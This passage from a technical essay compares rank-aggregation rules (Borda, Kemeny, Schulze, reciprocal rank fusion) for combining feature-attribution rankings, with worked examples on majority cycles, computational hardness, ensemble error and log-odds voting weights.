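Weights act more gradually under Borda. In the five-method example, the ranking A > B > C has 60% of the weight and still loses. A method is guaranteed to determine the Borda result only if its weight exceeds $(n-1)/n$, because a lead of one position in its own ranking has to outweigh a lead of up to $n-1$ positions in the others. This threshold is two thirds for three items and 95% for twenty.

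Squared Kemeny is a compromise that still works with pairs, minimising the weighted sum of squared Kendall distances. Lederer and colleagues prove that with two rankings, the result agrees with each on a share of the disputed pairs that matches its weight, up to rounding. In their example, rankings of six hotels by price and by user score disagree on ten pairs. With 70% of the weight on price, the result agrees with the price ranking on seven of those pairs and with the score ranking on three. On the A, B, C example, Squared Kemeny returns B > A > C, as Borda does. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (2025) proposes two variants of Borda with the same aim, which repeatedly add the current Borda winner to the combined list and then adjust the weights of the input rankings.

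Whether proportional influence is desirable depends on the purpose of the vote. Lederer and colleagues consider majority rule appropriate when the rankings are noisy estimates of one true order, and Kemeny is the maximum-likelihood estimate under the Mallows model, in which all rankings scatter around a true one. Attribution methods with a common target ranking fit this case. But a method with more than half the weight determines the Kemeny ranking by itself, and a weight of 0.51 usually reflects a small difference in estimated reliability, which is a weak reason to discard every other method. If one method does deserve more than half the weight, it can be used alone, without a Kemeny vote.

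### Majority cycles

Pairwise majorities do not always form a ranking. Take three of the rankings from the four-input model: saliency ($x_4, x_3$, then $x_1$ and $x_2$ tied), integrated gradients ($x_1, x_3, x_2, x_4$) and the concept difference ($x_2, x_4, x_3, x_1$). Two of the three put $x_4$ above $x_3$, two put $x_3$ above $x_2$, and two put $x_2$ above $x_4$. This is a majority cycle, so any ranking must contradict at least one of these majorities. With equal weights, Kemeny's rule gives a tie between rankings that put $x_2$, $x_3$ or $x_4$ first. These three methods measure different quantities, so their rankings should not have been combined, but noise can also cause cycles among methods that measure the same thing.

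*Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) describes how Kemeny's rule resolves a cycle of majority preferences. The rule picks the ranking with the lowest Kemeny score, which is the sum of two parts. The first is the total weight of the minority on every pair, which is the same for every ranking. The second is the sum of the margins of the majorities that the ranking overrules. The rule therefore breaks cycles by overruling the set of majorities with the smallest total margin.

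Suppose three methods have weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and rank A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B respectively. The majorities form a cycle:

| Majority | Support | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.65 to 0.35 | 0.30 |
| B over C | 0.75 to 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C over A | 0.60 to 0.40 | 0.20 |

Kemeny's rule reverses the narrowest majority, C over A, and ranks the items A > B > C. Borda's rule ranks B first, with 1.10 points to 1.05 for A and 0.85 for C.

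Cycles cannot occur if every pair has more than two thirds of the weight on one side. If more than two thirds rank A above B and more than two thirds rank B above C, then more than one third rank A above C. That leaves less than two thirds for C over A, so the majority must favor A over C. Madarasi shows that the Kemeny ranking is unique and easy to compute under this condition, but that the problem can be hard at exactly two thirds. Votes among a few methods rarely meet the condition. It requires unanimity on every pair with three equal methods, and at least four to one with five.

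The majorities may still have no cycles when the condition fails. Clémençon and Korba explain in *On aggregation in ranking median regression* that if there are no cycles and no tied pairs, the Kemeny ranking equals the Copeland ranking, which sorts items by how many others they beat. In the five-method example, A beats two items, B beats one and C beats none. Counting wins is far quicker than searching over rankings, so it makes sense to check for cycles first.

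### What Arrow's theorem implies

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that cycles are a symptom of a more general limit. With three or more items, no voting rule that turns every possible set of rankings into a single ranking can meet all three of these conditions:

1. If every method ranks $i$ above $j$, so does the combined ranking.
2. The combined order of $i$ and $j$ depends only on how each method orders $i$ and $j$, and not on the other items.
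3. No single method determines the result in every case.

Borda and Kemeny both violate the second condition. Deleting C from the five-method example moves A above B under Borda. Deleting B from the three-method cycle moves C above A under Kemeny, because the only remaining majority is the 0.60 for C over A.

The second condition matters for attribution because the list of items is partly arbitrary. An engineer decides whether to include constant features, how to divide an image into regions, and which layers' neurons to rank. Any of these choices can change the order of two items it does not directly involve, so it is best to fix the list before looking at the results.

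Borda is more sensitive than Kemeny to low-ranked items, however. Any run of consecutive items in a Kemeny ranking is in an optimal order for those items alone, since an order of the run that disagreed less with the input rankings would also reduce the disagreement of the whole ranking. Deleting items from the bottom therefore leaves an optimal ranking of the rest. Under Borda, a long tail of neurons in near-random order can change which neuron comes first, even if the whole tail ends up below it.

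Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use rankings. Averaging raw scores can satisfy all three conditions once the scales are fixed, but the choice of scale then affects the result, as the previous section showed. The theorem is also not about accuracy, so a rule that violates the second condition can still produce a ranking close to the target.

### Schulze and reciprocal rank fusion

The Schulze method resolves cycles by comparing chains of majorities. A chain from $i$ to $j$ is a sequence of items in which each beats the next, and its strength is that of its weakest link:

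$$p(i,j) = \max_{\text{chains } i = c_1, \dots, c_m = j}\ \min_k\, N(c_k, c_{k+1}),$$

with $p(i,j) = 0$ if no chain exists. Item $i$ ranks above $j$ if $p(i,j) > p(j,i)$. These comparisons never form a cycle.

In the three-method cycle, the chain from A to B is the direct majority, with strength 0.65. The chain from B to A goes through C and has strength 0.60, the smaller of 0.75 and 0.60. A therefore ranks above B. Comparing the other two pairs in the same way gives A > B > C, as under Kemeny.

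Kemeny and Schulze can give different rankings when items are near-duplicates. If we add an item D that every method ranks directly below C, keeping A on top means overruling both C over A and D over A, a total margin of 0.40. Overruling A over B means overruling a margin of only 0.30, so the Kemeny ranking becomes B > C > D > A. The Schulze ranking is A > B > C > D, because duplicating an item does not strengthen any chain. This is a practical advantage for Schulze, since strongly correlated features can act as near-duplicates in an attribution vote, although pooling the features first also avoids the problem.

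Reciprocal rank fusion comes from search engines, where it merges lists of results. It sorts items by

$$R(i) = \sum_l \frac{w_l}{k + r_l(i)},$$

where $k$ is a constant, usually 60. Like Borda it gives points by position, but a step near the top is worth more than one near the bottom. With $k = 0$ it becomes what Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020), in *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, call the Harmonic rule, with points 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

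The value of $k$ can change the winner. In the five-method example, A leads when $k$ is below 1, A and B tie at $k = 1$, and B leads when $k$ is above 1. At the usual value of 60, B scores 0.0812 and A scores 0.0809.

The effect of $k$ also depends on the length of the list. At the default $k = 60$ with 20 features, moving from second to first place is worth 1.7 times as much as moving from last to second last, so the rule is fairly close to Borda. With 3,000 neurons, the ratio is about 2,500, and the order of the lowest-ranked neurons hardly matters.

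### The cost of computing a Kemeny ranking

Borda and reciprocal rank fusion need one pass over the rankings and a sort. Kemeny is much harder to compute because there are $n!$ possible rankings, about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ for 20 items. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the number of items, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

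Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even for three rankings. Peters proved this in July 2026, using a construction that the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found, and Madarasi proved it independently. The question had been open for 25 years. Together with earlier work, the result means that the problem is easy for one or two rankings and hard for every fixed number from three upwards. Madarasi's proof covers the case in which the three rankings split two to one on every pair, so even combining three attribution methods can be hard.

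Hardness concerns growth, however, and 20 features are few enough for an exact answer. The usual approach is an integer programme. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if $i$ ranks above $j$ and 0 otherwise, and

$$\text{minimise} \sum_{i \neq j} c_{ij}\, N(j,i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_{ij} + c_{ji} = 1, \quad c_{ij} + c_{jk} + c_{ki} \le 2 .$$

The last condition applies to every three items and rules out cycles. With 20 features there are 190 pairs to decide and 2,280 of these conditions, which is a small problem for a standard solver. Another method finds the best order for every subset of the features, building each from the subsets with one feature fewer. There are about a million subsets of 20 features, so this takes seconds.

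With 3,000 neurons, the same programme has 4.5 million pairs and 9 billion conditions. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, report that solving times for the plain programme become unreasonable and highly unstable from about 100 items. They therefore settle as many pairs as possible before calling the solver. Suppose an optimal ranking placed $y$ above $x$ although a majority prefers $x$. Moving one past the other would gain that majority's margin but might lose agreement with the votes on pairs involving the items in between. If the margin exceeds the largest possible loss, no optimal ranking can place $y$ above $x$, and the pair is settled. The settled pairs then split the items into groups that the solver can handle one at a time.

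How well the procedure works depends on how much the rankings agree. Phung and Hamel generated sets of ten rankings of 500 items from a Mallows model, whose dispersion parameter runs from 0 (identical rankings) to 1 (random rankings). At a dispersion of 0.85, the procedure settled 99.2% of pairs in a third of a second, and the largest remaining group had 58 items on average. At 0.95, it still settled 94.5% of pairs, but the largest group contained 499 of the 500 items, so the problem had hardly shrunk.

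Attribution rankings are probably harder still. At a dispersion of 0.95, a ranking of 500 items reverses about 7% of the pairs in the true order, so two such rankings differ on at most 14% of pairs on average. By contrast, Neely and colleagues found no $\tau$ above 0.29 between unrelated attribution methods, so any two of them ordered at least 35% of pairs differently. An exact Kemeny ranking of thousands of neurons is therefore unlikely to be feasible unless the methods agree unusually well.

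### Approximating Kemeny on long lists

Several fast rules are guaranteed to produce a ranking whose Kemeny score is within a fixed factor of the minimum. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) lists a factor of 2 for the footrule ranking, 4 for Copeland and 5 for ordering by weighted pairwise wins, which is equivalent to Borda. In the five-method example, Borda's ranking has a score of 5 and the minimum is 4, a factor of 1.25.

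The footrule ranking minimises the weighted sum of absolute differences in position. Its Kemeny cost is at most twice the minimum, because the footrule distance between two rankings is at least their Kendall distance and at most twice that. The footrule ranking's Kemeny cost is therefore no more than its footrule cost, which is no more than the footrule cost of the Kemeny ranking. That is at most twice the Kemeny ranking's own Kemeny cost, which is the minimum. Finding the footrule ranking is a problem of assigning items to positions, which standard algorithms solve in a number of steps proportional to $n^3$.

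These guarantees are weak, because choosing the input ranking with the lowest total distance to the others also gives a total distance of at most twice the minimum, without any vote.

In practice, good heuristics come much closer to the minimum. In one test in Phung and Hamel's 2026 paper, each vote consisted of five rankings of 50 items. Their best method at one setting found an optimal ranking in 26 of 100 votes, but its total disagreement with the input rankings averaged only 0.13% above the minimum. With 20 rankings per vote, it found an optimal ranking in 90 of 100. A ranking with nearly minimal disagreement can still differ from the optimal one near the top, so the small gap does not guarantee the right top three.

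The same paper describes a simple way to improve any starting order. The method divides the order into short windows, puts the items in each window into an exact Kemeny ranking, then shifts the windows by half their length and repeats. For a fixed window size, the computation grows only linearly with the number of items.

| Rule | Steps grow with | 20 features | 3,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, reciprocal rank fusion | $n \log n$ | Instant | Instant |
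| Copeland | $n^2$ | Instant | Seconds |
| Schulze, footrule | $n^3$ | Instant | Minutes |
| Kemeny, exact | Exponential in the worst case | Seconds | Only if the methods largely agree |

Another option for neurons is to take the top 50 or so by Borda and compute an exact Kemeny ranking of these alone. A quick test is to check whether every neuron on the shortlist beats every neuron off it by a majority. If so, every Kemeny ranking of the full list begins with the shortlisted neurons, in an order that is optimal for them alone. If the test fails, adding the neurons that cause the failure to the shortlist may fix it.

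Cutting each method's list to its own top $k$ before the vote is riskier, because it discards information needed for the vote. Ayadi and colleagues simulated votes with 100 fairly noisy rankings of seven items. When they kept only the top two items of each ranking, Borda picked the same winner as with full rankings in 77% of cases and Copeland in 62%. If only short lists are available, Romano and colleagues suggest leaving a pair out of a method's vote when neither item is on that method's list.

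### What speaks for each rule

Borda is the easiest rule to explain and audit. Each item's total is the sum of one contribution per method, so an engineer can see which method lifted a surprising feature to the top. Borda is also the natural choice for combining two methods, because Kemeny would return the ranking of whichever method has more weight. Borda's main weakness is that the order of low-ranked items affects the totals even when that order means little. It therefore suits short lists in which most positions are meaningful, or longer lists in which nearly equal scores are treated as ties.

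Kemeny works best when at least three methods estimate the same target ranking, none of them holds more than half the weight, and the list has at most a few dozen items. It keeps noise at the bottom of the list from changing the order at the top. However, it ignores how strongly a method separates two items, and a 51 to 49 majority decides their order just as a unanimous vote does, unless the majority preferences form a cycle.

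Schulze is a reasonable substitute for lists with both cycles and groups of near-duplicate items, and it remains practical for a few thousand neurons. However, it does not minimise any simple distance to the voters' rankings, so it is harder to say what the combined ranking estimates.

Reciprocal rank fusion suits long lists when the user needs only the top few items, such as when choosing neurons for an experiment too demanding to run on all of them. A single method can put an item on the shortlist by ranking it first, which helps when each method finds important neurons that the others miss. However, a method whose top ranks are wrong can also put unimportant neurons on the shortlist. A small $k$ increases both effects.

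## When a vote beats the best single method in theory

There are exact conditions under which a combined ranking is closer to the target ranking than the best single method's ranking. The conditions for averaging (as in Borda) differ from those for majorities on pairs (as in Kemeny), but both depend mostly on how far the best method is ahead of the rest and how often the methods err together.

### What averaging guarantees

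Suppose an item's true value under the target is $t$. This can be a score or a position. Method $l$ gives the value $s_l$, and the weights $w_l$ are non-negative and sum to 1, so the weighted average is $\bar s = \sum_l w_l s_l$. Each method's error splits into two parts:

$$s_l - t = (s_l - \bar s) + (\bar s - t).$$

Now square both sides, multiply by $w_l$ and add up over the methods. The cross term is $2(\bar s - t)\sum_l w_l (s_l - \bar s)$, which is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. What remains is

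$$(\bar s - t)^2 = \sum_l w_l (s_l - t)^2 - \sum_l w_l (s_l - \bar s)^2 .$$

The squared error of the methods' average equals their average squared error minus the spread among them. Krogh and Vedelsby derived this for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994). Rieger and Hansen applied it to attribution in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019), using equal weights and summing the errors over all pixels of an image.

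If the target is 10 and three methods give 9, 10 and 14, their average is 11. The methods' squared errors are 1, 0 and 16, with a mean of 5.67. Their spread, the mean squared distance from 11, is 4.67. Subtracting the spread from the mean squared error gives the squared error of the average, which is 1. This is much lower than the methods' mean squared error, but higher than the error of the method that gave 10.

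The spread is never negative, so the combination's error is never above the average error of its members, and it is lower if any two methods disagree. Rieger and Hansen conclude from the equation only that the combination's error is below the "typical error", and the equation does not compare the combination with the best member.

The equation also holds for every possible $t$. Rieger and Hansen assume that a "true" explanation exists without saying which intervention defines it. They don't need to, because the averaged explanation beats the average member whether or not $t$ is the right target. So the result is not evidence that the methods measure what the engineer cares about.

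The spread doesn't involve $t$, so anyone can compute it, and Krogh and Vedelsby point out that it is a lower bound on the average squared error. Methods that disagree widely must therefore have a large average squared error, but close agreement may mean either that the methods are right or that they share a bias.

Even the guarantee about the average member applies only to Borda's mean positions, not to the ranking that comes from sorting them. Suppose the target is A > B, one method ranks A > B and two rank B > A. The methods' squared position errors are 0, 2 and 2, with a mean of 1.33. The mean positions are 1.67 for A and 1.33 for B, with a squared error of 0.89, which is better than the average member. Sorting them gives B > A, with a squared error of 2, which is worse than the average member.

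Converting the mean positions into a Borda ranking can at most quadruple the squared error. The Borda ranking is the closest ranking to the mean positions, so it is at least as close to them as the target ranking is. By the triangle inequality, it is then at most twice as far from the target as the mean positions are.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the decomposition to several other error measures, but the combination rule depends on the measure. An engineer who changes the measure cannot assume that the guarantee still applies under the old rule.

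### Two propositions that claim too much

Bhatt and colleagues, whose distance-minimising rules appeared in the previous section, give two results of the same kind for attribution scores, but they draw stronger conclusions than the mathematics supports.

Their Proposition 1 concerns sensitivity, the average distance between the explanation of an input and the explanations of nearby inputs with the same output. For two methods with weights $w$ and $1-w$, the sensitivity $\mu$ of the combination satisfies

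$$\mu_{\text{combined}} \le w\,\mu_1 + (1-w)\,\mu_2 .$$

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the combination is at most as sensitive as the most sensitive method alone. But it can be more sensitive than the least sensitive one. If one method gives identical scores to all nearby inputs, so its sensitivity is 0, and the other has a sensitivity of 1, their equal average has a sensitivity of 0.5.

They then propose to choose the $w$ that minimises sensitivity. The result can't be more sensitive than the steadier method, only because giving that method all the weight is one of the options. Their argument minimises an upper bound on sensitivity, and it does so by giving the steadier method all the weight, so it selects one method instead of combining the two. The true minimum can lie in between if the two methods' scores shift in opposite directions. Low sensitivity also doesn't show that a method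 is accurate, since a method that returns the same scores for every input has zero sensitivity.

Proposition 4 shows that the averaged explanation's error, meaning its distance from an optimal explanation, is at most the mean of the individual methods' errors. The average can still be worse than the best single method, although Bhatt and colleagues infer that aggregating does "better than when using one explanation function alone". If the optimal score is 10 and two methods give 10 and 14, the average is 12. Its error of 2 equals the mean of 0 and 4, which satisfies the bound but is more than the first method's error of 0.

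In this example, the average does no better than a random pick in absolute error, since both are off by 2 on average. It does better in squared error, with 4 against 8, because squaring penalises one large miss more than two moderate ones. Part of the claimed gain therefore comes from the choice of error measure.

Both propositions are best read as showing that averaging methods is, on average, no worse than picking one blindly. This has some value for people who choose a method by its reputation, as many of Krishna and colleagues' participants did. But anyone with evidence about which method is best needs a stronger result.

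### Two methods, one twice as noisy

To compare the average with the best method, we need the size of each method's errors and the correlation between them. The correlation $\rho$ is positive if the methods tend to err in the same direction on the same items. Let the errors average zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. This fits rankings without ties, where a method's position errors always sum to zero over the items. If the better method has weight $w$, the variance of the combined error is

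$$V = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2 .$$

*Too similar to combine* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) uses this formula, which goes back to Bates and Granger's 1969 work on economic forecasts.

Suppose two methods have errors with standard deviations 1 and 2 and correlation $\rho$. With equal weights, the variance of the combined error is $V = (1 + 4 + 4\rho)/4 = 1.25 + \rho$. The better method alone has a variance of 1, so the equal average beats it only if $\rho$ is below −0.25. The methods would have to make partly opposite errors, which is unlikely for attribution methods because they all query the same model and often share parts of their formulas.

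Unequal weights relax the condition. Start with all the weight on the better method and move a small amount $\varepsilon$ to the weaker one. The variance changes by about $-2\varepsilon + 4\rho\varepsilon$, which is a reduction if $\rho$ is below 0.5. In general, the weaker method deserves some positive weight if $\rho < \sigma_1/\sigma_2$. The best weight for the better method is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2},$$

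unless this exceeds 1, in which case the best non-negative choice is to use the better method alone.

| Error correlation | Variance, equal weights | Best non-negative weights | Variance, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.875 and 0.125 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.05 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 |

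At zero correlation, whether combining the two methods helps depends on the weights. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 cut the variance from 1 to 0.8, while equal weights raise it to 1.25.

The gap in quality between the methods matters as much as the correlation:

| Weaker method's standard deviation (better method = 1) | Equal weights win if correlation is below | Best non-negative weights win if correlation is below |
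|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Never | 0.33 |

Equally good methods gain from averaging unless their errors are identical. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that, for any number of forecasts, equal weights are optimal if all the error variances are the same and all pairs of errors have the same correlation. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), optimal weights never give a larger error variance than the best single forecast, provided that the forecasts are unbiased. This is because giving that forecast all the weight is one of the options. But an engineer has to estimate the variances and correlations, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the estimates are poor.

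Without the restriction to non-negative weights, the formula gives the weaker method a negative weight once $\rho$ exceeds $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$. This can help because, if both methods overestimate an item and the weaker one overestimates it more, the gap between them shows which way to correct the better method's estimate. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 and perfectly correlated errors, weights of 2 and −1 cancel the error completely. But if the correlation is actually 0.8, those same weights give a variance of 1.6, which is worse than the better method's variance of 1. Radchenko and colleagues find that the weights are very unstable when two forecasts are highly correlated and have similar variances, and that limiting negative weights usually helps. An attribution vote rarely has enough data to estimate the correlation precisely, so zero is a sensible lower limit for the weights.

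### More than two methods

For an equal average of $N$ methods, Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, writes the error variance as

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\,(\text{average variance}) + \frac{N-1}{N}\,(\text{average covariance}).$$

The variance of an equally weighted average of ten methods is one tenth of their average variance plus nine tenths of their average covariance. Five equally good methods, each with a variance of 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.6, have a combined variance of 0.68. Adding more such methods would bring it closer to 0.6, but never below.

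Adding weaker methods to one good method can be worse than useless. Suppose the good one has a standard deviation of 1 and the others 2. If all the errors are uncorrelated, an equal average draws level with the good method once there are two weaker ones and beats it from three upwards. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.25, the variance with $m$ weaker methods is

$$\frac{1 + 4m + m^2}{1 + 2m + m^2},$$

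which is above 1 for every $m$. No number of these weaker methods makes the equal average better than the good method alone.

Käso also gives a quick test. Let $r$ be the smallest error variance divided by the largest. If no correlation is negative, the equal average is at least as good as the best method whenever the average correlation is at most $(Nr - 1)/(N-1)$. For five methods, the limit is 0.75 if $r = 0.8$, 0.38 if $r = 0.5$, and 0.06 if $r = 0.25$. The test is conservative because it assumes every method in the average has the largest error variance, so an average that fails it may still beat the best method.

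Rieger and Hansen reported results consistent with this theory. They explained the predictions of five image classifiers with five gradient-based methods and with the unweighted average of the methods' normalised heatmaps. To score an explanation, they replaced the image's segments with an uninformative baseline, starting with the most relevant segment. A higher score means the classifier's output fell sooner.

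| Network | Best method | Second-best method | Average of five | Lead of the best method | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 77.8 | 77.7 | 81.1 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Xception | 75.0 | 74.8 | 76.7 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Inception | 78.7 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| VGG19 | 86.1 | 84.3 | 86.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| ResNet50 | 80.9 | 78.5 | 80.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The average beat the best method on four networks and tied with it on the fifth, which is more than the decomposition guarantees. The gain over the best method shrinks steadily as that method's lead grows, as the variance formula predicts. However, there are only five networks, and part of the pattern is arithmetic, since a high best score raises the lead and lowers the gain. ResNet50 and ResNet101 are versions of one design but sit at opposite ends of the table, which counts against Rieger and Hansen's alternative explanation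 that averaging helps more on complex networks.

Evidence on the other factor, correlation, comes from outside attribution. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) averaged probability forecasts by five language models on 113 yes-or-no questions about world events. It tested every permitted way to divide five forecasts per question among the models. The best combination used two forecasts from a fine-tuned open model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On a scale where constant 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect forecasts score 100, replacing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although it was only third in accuracy on its own. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that either could substitute for the other.

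All five models had accuracies within a few points of each other, so the correlation between them could determine which team did best. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, and they give no confidence intervals, so the order of the results is more trustworthy than the size of the differences.

### Votes on a single pair

The variance formula doesn't apply to Kemeny, which ignores the size of gaps. The relevant quantity is a method's accuracy on a pair, the probability that it puts the two items in the target order.

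The oldest result is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. It assumes that voters choose independently between two equally likely alternatives, and that each is right with the same probability $p > 1/2$. The majority's accuracy then rises with the number of voters and approaches 1 (as stated in Allouche, Lang and Yger, 2021, *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*).

| Accuracy of each method | 3 methods | 5 methods | 7 methods | 9 methods |
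|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 | 0.733 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.874 | 0.901 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.967 | 0.980 |

Even numbers of methods are omitted because adding one method to an odd number doesn't improve accuracy. A tenth method of equal accuracy either leaves the majority of nine unchanged or creates a tie, and breaking ties by coin toss gives the same accuracy as nine methods. When each method is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that larger majorities are less accurate. If each method is right on a pair only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine 27%.

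The voters here are equally accurate, so a vote that beats the average voter also beats the best one. When accuracies differ, a vote can beat the average without beating the best. If three independent methods have accuracies 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the majority is right when all three are right (0.392), when the strongest and exactly one of the others are right (0.336), or when only the strongest is wrong (0.098). The total is 0.826, slightly better than the strongest method alone. With accuracies 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, the total is 0.744, which is worse than the strongest method alone.

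The majority departs from the strongest method only when the two weaker ones agree against it, so what matters is who is usually right in that event. The weaker pair is right with probability $(1-p_1)p_2p_3$ and the strongest method with probability $p_1(1-p_2)(1-p_3)$. The majority wins if the first number is larger, or, after rearranging,

$$\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\cdot\frac{p_3}{1-p_3} > \frac{p_1}{1-p_1}.$$

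For a weighted vote of three methods to beat the strongest one, the odds of the two weaker methods, multiplied together, must exceed the odds of the strongest. If the strongest method has an accuracy of 0.8, its odds are 4. Two methods at 0.7 are enough to beat it, because their odds of 2.33 each multiply to 5.4. Two at 0.6 have odds of 1.5 each, and the product is only 2.25. Two equally accurate partners need an accuracy above two thirds when the strongest method is at 0.8, and above 0.75 when it is at 0.9.

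The same reasoning gives the best weights for any number of methods. Suppose some methods rank A above B and the rest rank B above A. Multiply the odds of the methods on each side. If the two orders were equally likely beforehand and the methods err independently, the side with the larger product is more likely to be right. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the best rule is a weighted vote with

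$$w_l = \ln\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}.$$

Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in 1982, and no other rule has a lower probability of error under these assumptions. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof along the lines above. Methods with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 get weights of 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. A method at 0.5 gets zero, and one below 0.5 gets a negative weight, since the opposite of its answer is right more often than not.

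*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this optimal vote beats every individual voter only when the strongest voter's weight is smaller than the sum of the others' weights. With three methods, this is the odds condition again, so the optimal vote on a pair is either a plain majority or the strongest method alone.

With more methods, finer differences in weight can matter, but the gain can be small. For example, if four methods with accuracy 0.6 join one with accuracy 0.8, the four weights sum to 1.62, more than the strongest method's 1.39. The optimal vote therefore overrules the strongest method only when all four weaker ones oppose it. Its accuracy is 0.805, half a percentage point better than the strongest method alone, while a plain majority of the five reaches only 0.752, about five points worse. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compares upper bounds on the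 two error rates and finds that, for voters not far above chance, the advantage of log-odds weights over a plain majority grows with the variance of the voters' accuracies. If all the methods are about equally accurate, log-odds weights are hardly worth using.

All of these figures assume independent errors, a premise that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated" in real groups. They replace it with weaker premises, under which large groups are better than small ones but still fallible. The errors of attribution methods are not independent either, because a quirk of the model can cause several methods to err on the same pair.

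### From pairs to whole rankings

Deciding every pair separately can produce a majority cycle, so a full ranking needs a model of how whole rankings go wrong. The standard one is the Mallows model, from 1957. Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, define it by a true ranking $\sigma$ and a number $\phi$ between 0 and 1, with

$$P(r) = \frac{\phi^{K(r,\sigma)}}{Z_n(\phi)},$$

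where $K$ is Kendall distance and $Z_n(\phi)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each extra reversed pair multiplies the probability by $\phi$, the dispersion parameter of the previous section.

Take three items with the true order A > B > C and $\phi = 0.5$:

| Ranking | Reversed pairs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 0 | 0.381 |
| B > A > C | 1 | 0.190 |
| A > C > B | 1 | 0.190 |
| B > C > A | 2 | 0.095 |
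| C > A > B | 2 | 0.095 |
| C > B > A | 3 | 0.048 |

A voter puts A above B with probability 0.67 and A above C with probability 0.76, so items further apart in the true ranking are easier to order. A voter orders two neighbours in the true ranking correctly with probability $1/(1+\phi)$, however many items there are.

Suppose each method draws its ranking independently from a Mallows model with the same true ranking but its own $\phi_l$. Allouche and colleagues use separate parameters of this kind for voters who submit sets of alternatives, and the step from probabilities to distances works the same way for rankings. The probability of the observed rankings is the product of the individual ones, and its logarithm is

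$$-\sum_l \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\phi_l}\right) K(r_l,\sigma) \;-\; \sum_l \ln Z_n(\phi_l).$$

The second sum doesn't depend on $\sigma$, so the maximum-likelihood estimate, the ranking that makes the data most probable, is the one that minimises the weighted sum of Kendall distances. This is the weighted Kemeny ranking, with each method weighted by its precision parameter, $w_l = \ln(1/\phi_l)$. If the parameters are equal, it is the ordinary Kemeny ranking. H. P. Young reached that result in the late twentieth century for Condorcet's own noise model, in which each voter orders each pair correctly with a fixed probability above one half. Condorcet had solved the problem only for up to three candidates.

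These weights have the same log-odds form as the optimal weights for a single pair, provided accuracy is measured on items that are neighbours in the true ranking. A method's accuracy on those items is $1/(1+\phi)$, so its odds are $1/\phi$, and the logarithm of those odds is its precision parameter. Accuracy averaged over all pairs is higher, so using it would overstate the precision.

Kemeny copies the ranking of any method with more than half the total weight, which is a fault only if the weights are wrong. With neighbour accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, the strongest method has 63% of the weight, so Kemeny returns its ranking unchanged. Under the Mallows model that is the most likely ranking, and the weaker methods add nothing. With accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the strongest method has 45% of the weight, and majorities decide.

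A maximum-likelihood ranking may also differ from the ranking with the smallest expected Kendall distance from the truth. A rule that minimised the expected distance would do at least as well on average as the best single method, because it could always return that method's ranking. The Kemeny ranking does not have this guarantee for long lists.

The Mallows model fits attribution badly in two ways. First, it assumes that every pair of neighbours is equally hard to order, but the bottom of an attribution ranking is usually much noisier than the top. Second, the meaning of $\phi$ depends on the length of the list. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, warn that with a fixed $\phi$, the share of reversed pairs falls towards zero as the list grows. At $\phi = 0.8$, their formula gives 35% of pairs reversed for 10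 items but only 7% for 100. In the data they examined, rankings did not become more accurate on longer lists as the model predicts, so a $\phi$ estimated on ten features should not be reused for a hundred neurons.

### What three to ten voters can achieve

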